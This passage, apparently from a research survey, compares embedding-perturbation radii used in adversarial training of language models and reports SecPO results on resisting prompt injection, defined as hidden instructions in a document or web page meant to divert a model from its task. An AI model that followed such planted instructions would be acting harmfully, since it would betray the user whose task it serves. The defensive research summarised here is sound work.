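*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) uses an L2 radius of 2.0 at four layers in each of three models, while *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) uses 6.0 at the embeddings and three later layers. Activations differ in size between models and layers, so these radii do not show which training is stricter. *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (2026) adjusts for scale by limiting each change to 25% of the average absolute value of the features.

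Researchers can show people a perturbed image and ask what they see, but a perturbed embedding usually corresponds to no text. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) measured the distances between the 30,522 token embeddings of BERT-tiny, a very small language model. The two closest tokens are 0.030 apart under L∞, and a typical token is 0.106 from its nearest neighbour. The paper uses radii of 0.001 and 0.002, so the ball around a token contains no other token. The original text is therefore the only thing in the ball that a person can read, and the perturbed points have no human label to compare with the original's.

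A larger ball might contain other tokens, but distance alone does not separate harmless replacements from harmful ones. The synonym attacks that Morris and colleagues studied use embeddings trained to push antonyms apart.

The radius is therefore a training setting, and researchers have to judge it by how the trained model handles real text. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) gives the method some theoretical support by proving, for a simplified model, that a larger embedding radius can lower an upper bound on the errors caused by altered inputs. Some newer methods, such as MixAT, also train on attacks made of real tokens. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) describes MixAT as an attempt to improve on embedding perturbations alone.

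Adding embedding perturbations to training does not always help. *SecPO* (2026) trains models to resist *prompt injection*, in which instructions hidden in a document or web page are meant to divert a model from its task. In one test, attacks on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters succeeded 1.8% of the time after the model was trained on ordinary text. With six versions of the training that added embedding perturbations, attacks succeeded between 2.2% and 7.0% of the time. These trials covered one model and one training objective, so the perturbations might work better in other settings.
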